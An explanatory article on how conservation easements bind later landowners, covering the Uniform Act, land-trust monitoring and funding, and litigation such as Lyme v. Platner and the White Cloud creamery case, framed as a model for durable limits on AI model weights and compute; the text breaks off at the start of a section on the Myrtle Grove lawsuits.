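# Conservation easements, and whether a similar restriction could bind AI model weights and compute

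## What a conservation easement is and how a land trust holds one

A conservation easement is a recorded interest in land that limits its use for a conservation purpose and binds later owners. The landowner keeps the title and may farm the land, live on it, sell it or leave it to heirs. A separate body, called the holder, owns the right to stop whatever the easement forbids, typically new building, subdivision, mining or the clearing of woodland. Some holders are public agencies, and many others are land trusts, which are charities that acquire and look after land or conservation easements.

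Conservation easements are mostly American and fairly new. In *Private Conservation Easements* (2009), the law professor Gerald Korngold credits William H. Whyte with popularising the term in 1959, when such easements still faced serious legal obstacles. Every American state has since passed a statute to remove those obstacles. Several Canadian provinces and Australian states, New Zealand, Kenya and a few other countries with English-derived law have adopted their own versions.

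An easement solves the problem of making a limit on an asset outlast the person who agreed to it. AI developers face the same problem when they promise to limit the use of their model weights (the numbers that training produces and that, with the code to run them, make up an AI model) or their compute (the chips and data centres that train and run such models), because a developer may later merge, be sold or go bankrupt. An outside steward might hold such a limit as a land trust holds an easement. Whether that could work depends on what makes easements last on land, and the example of a single farm shows the parts of the arrangement.

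### One farm and three owners

Suppose a farmer owns 200 acres at the edge of a growing town. A builder would pay $2 million for the land, but someone who wanted only to farm it would pay $1.2 million. The farmer signs a deed that gives a local land trust the permanent right to prevent any new house, road or subdivision. The trust signs its acceptance, and the county files the deed in its land records, where anyone who searches the title will find it. Ten years later, a younger farmer buys the farm at a farmland price. Twenty years after that, the younger farmer sells it to a company that plans to build forty houses.

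Neither the company nor the person who sold it the farm promised the land trust anything. If the company starts building anyway, the land trust can ask a court to stop the work and should expect to win. The original owner gave up the right to build, so no later owner could sell that right to the company. The company also had notice of the restriction, because the deed was recorded. Lawyers call this kind of restriction a servitude, meaning a right or duty that attaches to an asset and passes to successive owners.

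The land trust receives only the right to stop building on the farm. It cannot itself build there, plough the land or collect rent. Korngold points out that the most common easements, which protect scenery and natural features, need not open the land to visitors, and that the public benefits from the habitat or from being able to see the land from outside.

Under section 170(h) of the Internal Revenue Code, a landowner who donates a perpetual easement to a qualified holder for a recognised conservation purpose may deduct the easement's value from federal taxable income. That value is normally the drop in the land's market price, which is $800,000 in this example. Only perpetual easements qualify for the deduction, which is one reason most easements have no end date.

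### The common-law obstacles

Before legislatures stepped in, the company's lawyers would have had several good answers to the land trust.

A contract binds only the people who make it, so the trust needed a servitude, which can bind later owners of the land. Judges had developed the law of servitudes around neighbours. For example, the owner of a back lot may have a right of way across the front lot. That right serves the back lot and passes to whoever buys it, so lawyers call it appurtenant. The land trust's right serves no parcel and belongs to the trust itself, which makes it a right in gross. According to Korngold, the common law permitted restrictions only between neighbouring parcels, so an organisation that owned no land nearby could not hold one. If the trust had owned the meadow across the road, it could have taken the restriction for the meadow's benefit. Without the meadow, it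 had at best a promise from a farmer who had since sold the land.

The content of the restriction was a further obstacle. Unlike a right of way, which lets its owner do something on another's land, the land trust's right is negative, meaning that it stops an owner from doing something on the owner's own land. Judges had recognised only a handful of negative easements, chiefly against blocking a neighbour's light or air, removing the support of a neighbour's building or cutting off an artificial watercourse. None covered a ban on houses to preserve a meadow. The trust could instead try to present the deed as a restrictive covenant, a promise about land that courts of equity would enforce against a later buyer who knew of it. But those courts also required a benefited parcel. Nancy McLaughlin, in *Rethinking the Perpetual Nature of Conservation Easements* (2005), cites the leading restatement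 of servitude law for the view that the main difficulty was the courts' refusal to enforce a restrictive covenant in equity for someone who held its benefit in gross.

The old rules had a practical basis. A neighbour is easy to find and has a reason to bargain when circumstances change. An organisation in a distant city may have dissolved, lost its files or decided never to sell its rights, leaving the land restricted for a purpose that may have lapsed. Modern critics raise a similar worry about conservation easements. McLaughlin describes "island" easements, tracts that end up as patches of open space in a built-up area, where the restriction may do little for wildlife and may push new housing onto better habitat. Korngold adds that a distant non-profit answers to no local electorate, although the town may one day need the site for a school or a hospital. He still thinks easements are worthwhile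 on the whole, since they cost less than buying the land outright and landowners enter them freely. Legislatures agreed, and removed the old rules' obstacles by statute.

### What the Uniform Act changed

States legislated piecemeal at first. Massachusetts extended its statute to private land trusts in the late 1960s, and by the mid-1970s sixteen states had legislation of some kind. In 1981 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states to enact, issued the Uniform Conservation Easement Act. By McLaughlin's 2005 count, twenty-four states and the District of Columbia had adopted it in whole or in substantial part.

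The Act defines a conservation easement as "a nonpossessory interest of a holder in real property ..." for a conservation purpose. Those purposes include protecting natural, scenic or open-space values, keeping land available for farming or forestry, and preserving historic sites. "Nonpossessory" means the trust does not occupy the farm. The limitation is the ban on houses. An affirmative obligation might require the owner to mow a hay meadow every summer so that it does not turn to scrub.

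The Act restricts the role of holder to public bodies with power to hold interests in land and to charities whose purposes include conservation. The local land trust qualifies, but a rival builder or the farmer's brother does not. The drafters addressed the old worry about rights in gross by allowing only owners with a public purpose to hold them.

The holder must also agree. It has no rights or duties under the easement until it has accepted the easement and someone has recorded the acceptance. The Commission's *Uniform Conservation Easement Act Summary* notes that nobody can therefore create an easement unilaterally, so a farmer cannot impose a perpetual duty on an unwilling land trust. The farmer and the land trust also cannot reduce other people's existing rights in the land without their consent. If a bank already has a mortgage on the farm, the easement does not impair the mortgage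 unless the bank consents. A careful land trust gets the bank's signature first, because otherwise the bank might foreclose and sell the farm free of the restriction.

The central part of the Act is a list of objections that no longer defeat an easement. An easement is valid even if it benefits no neighbouring land, imposes a negative burden, is of a type the common law never recognised, or has been passed from one holder to another. It is also valid if the holder and the present owner never dealt with each other, which lawyers call a lack of privity. The company with the forty houses can therefore argue about what the deed means or whether circumstances have changed, but not that the deed is void against someone who was not a party to it.

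Under the Act, an easement is perpetual unless its own terms provide otherwise. The land trust may transfer the easement, but only to a recipient that is itself eligible to hold one. Permanent restrictions need some such rule because the charities that hold them can close.

The Commission's summary describes the third-party right of enforcement as unique. The deed may give the right to sue to a charity or public body that is eligible to hold the easement but does not hold it. For the farm, the land trust might own the easement while a state-wide conservancy has power to enforce it. A holder, a third party with this right, an owner of an interest in the land, or anyone authorised by other law may sue. That last category varies a good deal between states. *Third Party Enforcement of Conservation Easements* (Jay, 2005) explains that standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, depends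 on each state's enabling statute, case law and other legislation. Illinois, for example, allows anyone who owns property within 500 feet of the restricted land to sue.

The drafters chose not to set a rule for changing or ending an easement. They referred instead to existing doctrines such as changed conditions and, for charitable property, cy pres, the court procedure for changing a charitable purpose that has become impossible or impracticable. They also left in place judges' common practice of reading doubtful restrictions in the owner's favour. Burnett (2013), a member of the drafting committee, concludes in *The Uniform Conservation Easement Act* that the Act achieved its narrow purpose of removing the common-law impediments very well. He adds that its simplicity may turn out to be a weakness as well as a strength, depending on how courts read it.

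As a result, state laws vary significantly. McLaughlin (2022), in *State-of-the Art*, finds that all fifty states now have an enabling statute, but that some statutes do not address key issues at all. Massachusetts requires government approval before a private easement takes effect. North Dakota caps any easement at ninety-nine years, so a restriction on the farm would eventually expire there.

### The holder's routine

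Even after the deed is recorded with the county, someone has to inspect the farm for violations. Otherwise, a prohibited house may be built before the land trust finds out, and a judge may then be reluctant to order it torn down.

The work starts around the time of signing with a baseline report, which uses maps, photographs and written descriptions to record the buildings, tracks, fields and woods as they are at that time. The owner and the land trust both sign it. If a later owner claims that a gravel road was there before the easement, the trust can use the baseline as evidence that it wasn't. The record has to stay usable as the land changes, so the Land Trust Alliance (2022), the umbrella organisation for American land trusts, tells members in its practice guidance to tie later documentation of changes to the baseline and to store it as securely as the original.

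The trust then monitors the property, usually once a year. Someone from the trust walks or drives the land, compares it with the baseline, takes photographs, talks to the owner and files a report. Under the Alliance's guidance, monitoring is a condition of both accreditation and enrolment in the land trusts' insurance scheme. The conversation with the owner may matter as much as the inspection. The younger farmer in the example took on the restriction when buying the property, possibly without reading the deed closely, and a visit soon after the sale costs far less than a dispute about a half-built garage.

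Suppose that in the thirty-first year the visitor finds survey stakes and a new road. The trust checks the deed and the baseline, then sends the company a notice of violation, in which it identifies the clause, asks the company to stop, and sets a date for restoring the land. The two sides then negotiate. The company may take up the road and reseed the strip, or they may find that the deed already allowed a smaller track to the hayfield. If the company refuses to comply, the trust sues for an injunction, a court order to stop the work and usually to restore the land. The violator may also be someone other than the owner, such as a neighbour who fells trees across the boundary without the owner's knowledge, in which case the owner and the trust are on the same side.

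All this assumes a competent holder, but Korngold reports that some non-profits fail to monitor or enforce their easements, or even to know which ones they own. He attributes this to thin funding and weak governance. The public has a stake because, by his figures, donors deducted $1.49 billion for conservation and historic easements in the 2003 tax year alone. He would like state attorneys general, who supervise charities for the public, to sue more often when holders do not, and suggests paying for this with a one-time fee when an easement is recorded. He concedes that their offices were laying off staff when he wrote.

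### Co-holders and back-up holders

A deed can also prepare for a weak holder by bringing in a second organisation. The farmer can do this in roughly three ways.

The local land trust and the county, for example, may own the easement jointly as co-holders. The trust can make the yearly visit and the county's lawyers can go to court if needed. A well-drafted deed will require both holders to sign any amendment. This arrangement protects the farm if one holder is lax, but it also lets either one block sensible changes, and each may assume that the other is monitoring the farm.

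A back-up holder owns nothing at first, but the deed names it to take over the easement if the first holder dissolves, ceases to qualify or, under some deeds, neglects its duties. The trigger needs careful wording because neglect is harder to prove than dissolution. When a trigger occurs, the back-up must still exist, be eligible, and be willing to take on an easement that may come with an unresolved violation and no money.

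A third-party enforcer under the Uniform Act does not become the holder. Jay describes its right to enforce as additional to the holder's, or as a backup for it. In the example, the state-wide conservancy could sue the company even if the local trust were no longer willing to, but it would have no routine duty to visit the farm and so might not learn of a violation in time. The arrangement works best when the deed requires the holder to send its monitoring reports to the third-party enforcer.

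### Paying for a permanent duty

Each of these bodies needs an income for as long as the restriction lasts. The usual method is an endowment. If a trust spends a fixed share of a fund each year and leaves enough in it to keep pace with inflation, the fund it needs is

fund = yearly cost / payout rate.

If the visit, travel, report and a few phone calls to the owner cost $1,200 a year, and the trust can safely pay out 4% of a fund each year, the fund must hold $1,200 / 0.04 = $30,000. At a payout rate of 3% the trust needs $40,000, and at 5% it needs $24,000. If costs rise one percentage point a year faster than inflation, the trust must subtract that point from the 4% payout rate, which again gives $40,000. A land trust can ask the donor for this money at the outset, so it may ask the farmer who gives up $800,000 in land value to contribute cash as well.

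None of that pays for a lawsuit. A trust with thirty such farms would have a fund of $900,000, which yields $36,000 a year. A single $100,000 suit would use up nearly three years of that income. If the trust paid for it out of capital, the remaining $800,000 would yield $32,000 a year, and the trust would permanently lose the money to monitor three of its farms. A wealthy opponent can also work out how much a suit would hurt the trust's finances.

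The cost of legal challenges can make it hard for a land trust to enforce an easement. In the summer of 2008, Rissman and Butsic (2010) surveyed a random sample of 311 land trusts from the Land Trust Alliance's membership, and 205 responded. Half reported a legal challenge, and a quarter of those said that financial barriers had hindered them in pursuing one. Land trusts that enforce their easements can also face cross-claims from landowners or neighbours, some for millions of dollars, over alleged misrepresentation or emotional distress.

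The Alliance responded by pooling the risk. In 2011 it formed Terrafirma, an insurer owned by its member land trusts, which covers the cost of defending their easements and the land they own outright against violations and legal challenges. Thirty farms are too few to spread the cost of a bad case, but several thousand may be enough. The Land Trust Alliance (2021) urges members to file a claim at the first hint of trouble, even if they aren't sure there is a problem. Many evidently wait, or don't check for problems. According to the Land Trust Alliance's *2024 Land Conservation Trends in Permanence* (2025), 82% of Terrafirma's refusals of cover involve a problem that had gone unaddressed for more than a few years, and about 53% involve boundaries and trespassers. A trust that skips the $1,200 visit may therefore have to fund the $100,000 suit without insurance.

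### How much land, and how many violations

The most recent national figures are for the end of 2020. They come from a census that the Land Trust Alliance runs every five years, and the Alliance's *Gaining Ground* gives them alongside the 2010 and 2015 figures.

| Millions of acres | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under easement | 12.8 | 16.6 | 20.2 |
| Owned by land trusts | 7.2 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
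| Acquired and passed on to others | 10.6 | 12.2 | 13.1 |
| Protected by other means | 14.0 | 17.4 | 18.1 |
| Total | 45.8 | 54.9 | 61.1 |

Easements grew by 58% over the decade, and outright ownership by 17%. The longer trend is steeper still: McLaughlin gives 128,001 acres under easement in 1980 and more than five million in 2003, counting only local, state and regional land trusts. (The totals in the table are slightly larger than the sums of their parts in some years, because some organisations did not break their acreage down.)

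Of the 1,281 land trusts active in 2020, 465 had accreditation, which involves an outside review of governance, finances and stewardship. These accredited trusts held 81% of the acreage that land trusts owned or had under easement. The weak holders that Korngold worries about may therefore be numerous but hold a modest share of the land. The Land Trust Alliance's *About the Census* lists fall 2026 as the release date for the next census, with more than 400 organisations taking part.

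The census leaves out easements that government agencies hold, and no national rule requires anyone to report one. The National Conservation Easement Database was meant to combine public and private records, and by 2018 it listed over 130,000 easements on 24.7 million acres. But its funding ran out, and its managers stopped actively updating it in January 2025. To find out whether a particular farm is restricted, a buyer still has to search the title in the county records.

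The *2015 Census Report* puts land trusts' endowments and dedicated funds at $2.18 billion. A 4% payout would be about $87 million a year, or about $3.60 for each acre the trusts then owned or had under easement. At that average, the 200-acre farm would get a little over $700 a year, well short of $1,200. The comparison is rough because a visit to 2,000 acres does not cost ten times as much as a visit to 200, and trusts can also pay for stewardship out of current donations.

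There are only occasional surveys of violations, and they are old. Besides the 2008 survey, there is a study of land trusts that Melissa Danskin published in the Alliance's journal in 2000. It included twenty-one cases in which a violation had led to litigation. The violator was a third party in two cases and a later owner of the land, who had not signed the easement, in the other nineteen.

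## Two suits against later owners

The defendants in two suits that reached state supreme courts in 2016 and 2017 were later owners of the land, like most of the violators in Danskin's cases. In Connecticut, a land trust won an order to turn a riverside lawn back into a meadow. In Virginia, another holder failed to stop a vineyard owner from opening a creamery and tasting room on a restricted farm. On appeal, both buyers argued about what their deeds allowed, and neither argued that a deed could not bind someone who had not signed it. The Connecticut deed was much clearer than the Virginia one.

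### A meadow in Connecticut

In 1981, the owner of a property on the Connecticut River in Lyme signed a declaration of restrictive covenants in favour of the local land trust, which was recorded in the town's land records. The declaration covers a large meadow and a smaller wood, which together make up about 14.3 of the property's 18.7 acres. The house stands on the other 4.4.

Chief Justice Rogers (2017), in *Lyme Land Conservation Trust, Inc. v. Platner*, quotes the easement's main terms in full. The first article contains nine prohibitions. Among other things, nobody may build a structure, bring in soil or sand, dig soil out, or clear or destroy trees, grasses or other vegetation, and the woodland must stay in "a state of natural wilderness". The second article reserves five rights to the owner, one of which covers growing crops, flowers and hay, planting trees and shrubs, grazing livestock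 and mowing grass. Where a reserved right conflicts with a prohibition, the reserved right prevails.

Fleur Hahne Lawrence, who had owned the property since 1997, mowed the meadow twice a year, once at the end of July when the birds had finished nesting and again around Thanksgiving. Beverly Platner bought it from her in May 2007 and began mowing as often as twice a week. She added topsoil, put in an irrigation system, sowed lawn grass, and hired a contractor to apply lime, fertilisers and pesticides, until the original grasses were gone. She removed truckloads of grass and soil from around the trees to make beds for ornamental plants. In the wood, she mowed down the undergrowth. She spread sand by the river to make a beach and, with a permit from the town's wetlands commission but over the trust's objections, moved her driveway partly onto the protected land.

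The trust tried to persuade her to stop, then sued in October 2009 when that failed. The state attorney general joined the suit to represent the public's interest. According to The Day's *Court finds in favor of Lyme Land Conservation Trust in long-running dispute*, a local newspaper report, Platner's lawyers argued that the trust did not hold the restriction, because the land records named it as the "Lyme Conservation Trust", without the word "Land". The Land Trust Alliance's *Lyme Land Conservation Trust v Platner (Lyme I)* (2017) notes that the court refused early on to dismiss the case on this ground but left the question for trial.

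Platner's main defence was her reserved right to mow grass. The trial judge, Joseph Koletsky, accepted that if she had only mowed, she might have had a fair claim that she did not knowingly break the deed. But her husband testified that they had set out to make the field resemble the lawn around the house. The state supreme court agreed with the judge that the mowing was incidental to installing a lawn, which no reserved right covered. It also agreed that some of the plants she mowed in the wood were not grass.

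She also pointed out that the declaration did not mention fertiliser, irrigation or new grass seed. The court called this argument meritless because the declaration prohibited the destruction of vegetation and so did not have to list the ways someone might destroy it. The court conceded that the deed expressly allowed her flowers and shrubs. It found the text clear enough to decide the case without consulting the deed's general statement of purpose.

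Platner then argued that nobody had proved what the land looked like in 2007, so no court could order her to restore it. The trust's expert, a botanist named Glen Dreyer, had worked this out from old maps and photographs, the plants growing next door, and a report by a consultant who inspected the property for the trust in November 2007. The court accepted his reconstruction and held that the trust did not need an inventory of every plant species. For the beach, the trust had an invoice for 22.5 tons of sand and two reports from the same visit that the beach had grown 25 to 30 feet inland. Much of the winning evidence therefore came from an inspection six months after the sale.

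### What the restoration cost

Koletsky ordered Platner to stop the frequent mowing, replant the meadow with small plugs of native plants, disable the irrigation system, take out the beds around the trees, let the undergrowth return and repair the riverbank. He had also ordered her to remove the part of the driveway on protected land, but the two sides agreed to leave it in place, and in exchange Platner put another piece of her land under the restriction.

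She objected that a court could only return the land to its exact earlier condition, which included invasive plants. The supreme court disagreed. The deed and two state statutes broadly allowed injunctions or other equitable relief, and a judge could reasonably order something close to the old meadow without the invasive plants.

A Connecticut statute lets a court award damages of up to five times the cost of restoration against anyone who encroaches on a conservation easement, depending on how wilful the violation was and how much harm it did. Dreyer had estimated that his plan would cost between $90,000 and $100,000, and Koletsky awarded $350,000, three and a half times the higher figure. Koletsky later adopted a different plan, which called for planting plugs into the existing turf instead of stripping it by machine and replanting, but no one gave him an estimate of its cost. If the new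 plan cost less than $70,000, the award would exceed the statutory maximum, so the supreme court sent the damages back to the trial court to be recalculated.

Koletsky had also awarded the trust $300,000 in legal fees. In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers unless a contract or statute provides otherwise, but the 1981 declaration made a losing defendant liable for the trust's reasonable fees. The supreme court upheld the award except for about $12,000 that the trust had spent opposing the driveway before the wetlands commission, because that was a separate proceeding in which the trust had won nothing. Without the fee clause or the statute, a trust like the one in the earlier example, with thirty farms and a $900,000 stewardship fund, would have spent a third of that fund to win this case.

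The recalculation led to another appeal. According to the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Lyme Land Conservation Trust, Inc. v. Beverly Platner et al* (2019), Koletsky heard evidence from both sides, put the cost of the new plan at $242,244, and awarded $350,000 again. The award was now less than one and a half times the cost and far below the limit of about $1.2 million. But a state statute bars a judge from retrying a case after the supreme court has reversed the judgment, and the court held that this applies even when it has reversed only the damages. On the last day of 2019, it sent the damages question to a new judge.

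By then Platner was arguing that the plan was unnecessary because the land had restored itself over three growing seasons. The Land Trust Alliance's *Lyme Land Conservation Trust, Inc. v. Platner (Lyme VI)* (2019) describes a later ruling in which the judge refused to reconsider the whole 2015 plan but allowed a hearing on changes to it because seven years had passed. So about thirteen years after it sued, and long after it had proved its case, the trust still had to argue about what Platner should plant.

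### A creamery in Virginia

In 2001, a company called Caeli Farms gave Wetlands America Trust an easement on its farm of about 400 acres in Loudoun County, Virginia. The trust is a charity that supports Ducks Unlimited, a waterfowl conservation group. Caeli Farms later divided the farm in two, and in 2008 it sold one half to White Cloud Nine Ventures, which owned a vineyard of about 50 acres next door. White Cloud planned to plant more vines, graze dairy cows and grow wheat on the new land. It also began to put up a building where its tenant would make cheese and bread, store ageing wine, and serve and sell all three to the public. The project also included a parking lot, a road and a bridge.

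The trust sued, alleging fourteen violations. After a five-day trial without a jury, the judge ruled mostly for the owner. The Land Trust Alliance's *Wetlands America Trust, Inc. v. White Cloud Nine Ventures, LLC duplicate letter* (2017), a summary of the case for land trusts, lists the few points the trust won. White Cloud had to correct a buried utility line that impaired the flow of a stream, and it could hold weddings and music festivals only on a minimal scale. The Virginia Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision by five votes to two on 12 February 2016. Justice McClanahan wrote the majority opinion, *Wetlands America Trust, Inc. v. White Cloud Nine Ventures, L.P* (2016).

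The easement allowed "farm buildings" but did not define them. The majority looked first at Virginia's building code, which defines a farm building as one used mainly for purposes such as storing, producing, displaying, sampling or selling the farm's products, and then at a dictionary that defines agriculture to include preparing and marketing produce. Neither source was binding. The owner had a better argument from the easement itself, which expressly permitted "industrial" and "commercial" agricultural activities and was written in the expectation that farming would change with technology. The majority concluded that the building could hold the creamery, the bakery and the tasting room, provided that the milk, the wheat and at least some of the grapes came from the property.

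The easement also prohibited building on "any highly erodible areas as identified by the U.S. Department of Agriculture". Both sides agreed that the department's maps showed highly erodible soil on the property, but the department had mapped cropland to reduce wind and rain erosion on ploughed fields, and had not rated individual building sites. Another clause let the owner grade the land where a permitted building required it. To reconcile the two clauses, the court held that the soil should be tested after the grading. The trust's expert had explained the department's criteria and calculations, but had never visited the property and had no information about the site after grading. Because the trust had the burden of proof, it lost on this issue.

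On this reading, an owner may be able to turn a prohibited site into a permitted one by bulldozing it. The Land Trust Alliance calls the reasoning "rather strained". The trust was still partly responsible for the result, since a soil test at the finished site might have won it this point even under the court's interpretation.

The trust fell back on the easement's general purpose of keeping the land predominantly in its natural, scenic and open condition, as recorded in a baseline report. Its lawyers argued that a visitor in a hundred years should find the property looking almost exactly as it did in 2001. The court replied that the same clause also protected "permitted agricultural pursuits", so the farm did not have to stay as the baseline recorded it. The trust and its wildlife habitat expert also said the project as a whole would significantly harm wildlife, but two biologists for White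 Cloud called the effects minor, and the trial judge believed the biologists.

The trust lost two other points without a ruling on what the easement meant. The first concerned the new bridge, which stood within 200 feet of a stream despite the easement's ban on structures there. The courts refused to consider the bridge because the trust had not mentioned it in its complaint. The second concerned a rule against structures more than 400 feet from the main road. Before the suit, the trust's employees had indicated to White Cloud that the rule did not apply to this parcel, and the trial judge held the trust to that position.

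### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

When a restriction on land has two reasonable readings, Virginia's courts resolve substantial doubt in favour of the free use of property and against whoever wants to enforce the restriction. They have followed this rule, called strict construction, for over a century. The trust argued that strict construction should not apply to conservation easements because the state's legislation favoured them, above all the Code of Virginia's *Virginia Conservation Easement Act* (1988), the state's version of the Uniform Act.

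McClanahan accepted that the Act had changed the common law by allowing perpetual restrictions in gross. But under Virginia law, a statute displaces an older rule only where the two are "directly and irreconcilably opposed", and the Act did not then mention interpretation. It provided that people may create, convey, modify or end a conservation easement in the same way as other easements, and she took this as approval of the ordinary rules. She added that the legislature must have seen strict construction as an incentive to draft clearly, since these restrictions last for ever.

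Justice Roush, joined by Senior Justice Lacy, dissented. In her view, the courts had adopted strict construction because public policy once disfavoured easements in gross, and that policy had since reversed. Virginia's constitution has committed the state to protecting its land since 1971, and statutes in favour of conservation go back to 1966. She preferred the usual rule for deeds, which reads ambiguous language against whoever granted the right and in favour of whoever received it, here the trust. The majority replied that no Virginia case had put that rule ahead of strict construction, and that courts usually need it to decide how much property a deed conveys. The dissenters would have sent the case back for the trial judge to interpret the easement again without the presumption in the owner's favour, and did not say who should have won.

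McLaughlin (2022), in *Enforcing Conservation Easements*, sides with the dissent. She argues that no drafter can list every use of a piece of land over an unlimited future. Someone writing an easement fifty years ago could not have predicted mobile-phone towers. Drafters therefore state a purpose and provide that it will decide any use they did not foresee, as in the White Cloud easement. She also notes that buyers have at least constructive notice of the restriction and typically pay less for the land because of it. If courts favour the owner whenever the wording is doubtful, they strongly encourage owners to test the restriction and discourage holders from suing.

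This is a good answer to the majority's point about incentives, but it fits the case less well. A winery with a tasting room was foreseeable in 2001, and the drafters could have defined a farm building. It is also unclear whether a different presumption would have stopped the creamery, because the majority relied heavily on the easement's permission for commercial and industrial agriculture. A different presumption might well have reversed the ruling on the erodible-soil clause.

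### Eight years over a footpath

Another Virginia holder had an even longer legal dispute. In *Mount Aldie, LLC v. Land Trust of Virginia, Inc. (second appeal)*, Levin (2021) describes a 2008 easement on 60 wooded acres, with tighter rules for a 100-foot strip along the Little River. The company Mount Aldie bought the land in 2009. Four years later, it bulldozed 1,100 feet of a historic footpath in the strip, widening it until it looked more like a woods road. The company also damaged a rocky outcrop and a grotto, and laid brick pavers in a natural spring.

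The trial court ruled for the trust, reasoning that another clause required the trust's approval for larger clearings. The state supreme court reversed. It held that widening an existing path did not make a "new opening or clearing", and that the strip had its own rules. Those rules let the owner disturb the ground without first asking the trust where "reasonably necessary" to remove dead or diseased trees or to make foot or horse trails. Back in the trial court, an advisory jury found that the company had stayed within these limits. The judge overruled the jury on the outcrop, the grotto and the spring, ordered the company to restore them, and awarded the trust its costs and legal fees.

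On a second appeal, the supreme court reversed that as well, because the trust's original complaint had not mentioned the damage to the spring and the rocks. After eight years of litigation, the trust had neither a restoration order nor its fees, though it had insurance from Terrafirma, the land trusts' own insurer, to help with its legal costs. Levin thinks appeal courts rarely apply the rule about complaints so strictly after so long, and he reads the two Virginia cases together as a sign that the court leaned towards landowners.

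In March 2021, Virginia's governor signed legislation requiring courts to construe an easement under the Act "in favor of achieving the conservation purposes for which it was created", whatever any other law provides. The Piedmont Environmental Council's *Conservation Community Celebrates Passage of Bipartisan Easement Legislation* (2021) reports that it had broad support from both parties. The legislation overturns the presumption that the majority applied in White Cloud. The new rule does not help a holder that leaves a violation out of its complaint or calls an expert who has not seen the site.

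### How other states read easements

In March 2016, according to the Land Trust Alliance, only California, Pennsylvania and West Virginia had statutes directing courts to read easements in favour of conservation. Such provisions had helped produce favourable rulings from a California appeal court in 2010 and a federal court in Pennsylvania in 2013. The "same manner as other easements" wording that McClanahan relied on appeared in twenty-nine state statutes, so a court in any of those states could follow her reasoning.

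Some courts have reached the opposite result without a special statute. McLaughlin cites a Massachusetts appeals court that read a conservation easement according to its apparent protective purpose in 2002. She also cites a New Hampshire court that looked to the purpose of an agricultural easement in 2000 and upheld a state agency's refusal to allow a 5,500-square-foot house. Connecticut has not chosen between the two approaches. Both sides in the Lyme case asked the supreme court to choose, but Rogers declined because the deed was clear.

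Newer disputes raise similar arguments. In a suit by the Vermont Land Trust, the plaintiffs found unauthorised structures in YouTube videos posted by a man living on the land, according to a Vermont Judiciary ruling that cites papers filed in September 2024. In emails to the trust's lawyer, he admitted building them but claimed that the trust had no rights in a 13-acre lot added to the original deed in 2017.

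### Writing a test that will still work

The Lyme declaration was twenty-six years old when Platner bought the land and thirty-six when the supreme court enforced it. Its drafter could not have known which machines or chemicals a future owner would use, but did not need to, because the key sentence prohibits a result, the clearing or destruction of vegetation. A judge can check for that result with photographs and a botanist's testimony. The White Cloud easement instead depended on the category of farm buildings, which changes as farms take up new lines of business, and the owner could point to a broad definition in the state's building code.

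Drafters also need to take care with figures and official standards. The White Cloud easement limited farm buildings to 4,500 square feet of "ground area", but the trial judge measured only the foundation and left out a deck on piers. A better clause would have said whether decks count. The erodibility clause borrowed a standard a government agency had designed for another purpose, and did not say when to apply it. The drafters could have attached the relevant map to the deed and required the owner to test the soil before any grading. Levin suggests a maximum width for the footpath at Mount Aldie.

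Some matters will always call for judgement, but a deed can specify in advance who decides them. The Lyme declaration exempts "beneficial and selective" forestry from its wilderness rule, but only to the extent that the trust finds the work necessary or appropriate. At Mount Aldie, the owner alone could decide what was reasonably necessary, and the trust could challenge that decision only after the bulldozers had finished. If the deed had required the holder's written approval, the dispute would have come before the spring and the rocks were damaged. Requiring written approval can also protect a holder from casual remarks by its own staff. Wetlands America Trust lost the 400-foot rule because of such remarks.

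The Land Trust Alliance also advises drafters to include a clause under which courts should resolve doubts in favour of conservation. The White Cloud easement had no such clause. Drafters can follow all this advice in new easements, but the holder of an old one needs the present owner's agreement to amend it, and an owner who benefits from vague wording has little reason to agree.

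## Myrtle Grove: a holder agrees to loosen the terms

Sometimes the owner asks for an amendment to gain more freedom, and the holder agrees. Neither of them then has a reason to defend the original terms. This nearly happened in Maryland in 1994, even though the holder, the National Trust for Historic Preservation, was a national charity with a charter from Congress and its own lawyers.

### The gift and the sale

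Myrtle Grove is a former tobacco plantation of about 160 acres on Maryland's Eastern Shore, with a manor house from about 1734. McLaughlin (2006), in *Amending Perpetual Conservation Easements*, reconstructs the dispute over it from court papers, letters and interviews. Margaret Donoho inherited the property in 1963, and her brother received the family's other 425 acres. He soon sold his share for development into five-acre house lots, which she deeply resented. In 1975 she gave the National Trust a perpetual easement on her own land and claimed a federal tax deduction for it.

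The deed protected the scenic and historic character of all 160 acres. It prohibited subdivision, except that one of her descendants could split off a single lot of at least five acres for a house. It did not mention amendment.

Donoho died in 1988. Before her heirs sold the property, their lawyer asked the National Trust whether a later buyer could break the easement. Richard Bierce, the architect who ran the easement programme, replied that such restrictions never "dissolve" and that the possibility of modifying them was "so remote as to be negligible". The heirs then used the exception to split off a 45-acre lot. In 1989 they sold both pieces, still under the easement, for $3 million to a private trust that Herbert Miller, a Washington developer, had set up for his wife.

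By their own account, the Millers spent more than $2.5 million on the property, and the restoration won two architecture awards. They also bought an unrestricted 20-acre wood beside the entrance drive. In 1992 they tried to sell everything for $6.5 million, and later for $5.5 million, but found no buyer. Their estate agent suggested subdividing.

### The letter of February 1994

The Millers took the idea to the National Trust, whose president signed a "concept approval letter" in February 1994. Under its terms, the original easement would shrink to 47 acres around the manor house. The 45-acre lot would become three house lots and the remaining 60 acres or so would become three more, increasing the property from two lots to seven. In return, the Millers would preserve a 100-foot strip of trees along the drive and accept more detailed duties to maintain the land and buildings. They would also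 pay the National Trust $68,700: a $2,100 fee, $21,600 for monitoring and enforcement, and $15,000 from the sale of each of three lots.

The National Trust's staff had reasons to agree. The 1975 deed required little maintenance and came with no money for monitoring. The staff cared most about the historic buildings, which the Millers had looked after very well. The staff also thought the holder and the owner could settle the matter between themselves, because Maryland's statute allows the release of a conservation easement "in the same manner as other easements". Stefan Nagel, one of the National Trust's lawyers at the time, told McLaughlin that nobody there had considered whether the easement might be a charitable trust, meaning property that must be used for a public purpose and that the state attorney general normally supervises.

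They had also made a mistake about the strip of trees. The existing easement protected the land beside the drive to a depth of 200 feet, so the Millers were offering something the National Trust already had.

Donoho's daughter wrote of her "sense of outrage and betrayal". She pointed out that her mother could have kept the right to sell some farmland and had an easier old age, and that a developer's family would now collect the profit Donoho had denied her own. Preservation Maryland and other conservation groups also objected. On 1 June 1994 the county planning commission shelved the subdivision plan until it was clear whether the parties had legal authority to amend the easement. The National Trust at first defended the deal. Then its general counsel investigated, concluded that the staff had not considered the donor's intent, and on 27 June withdrew the approval as "improvidently granted".

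### Two lawsuits and a payment

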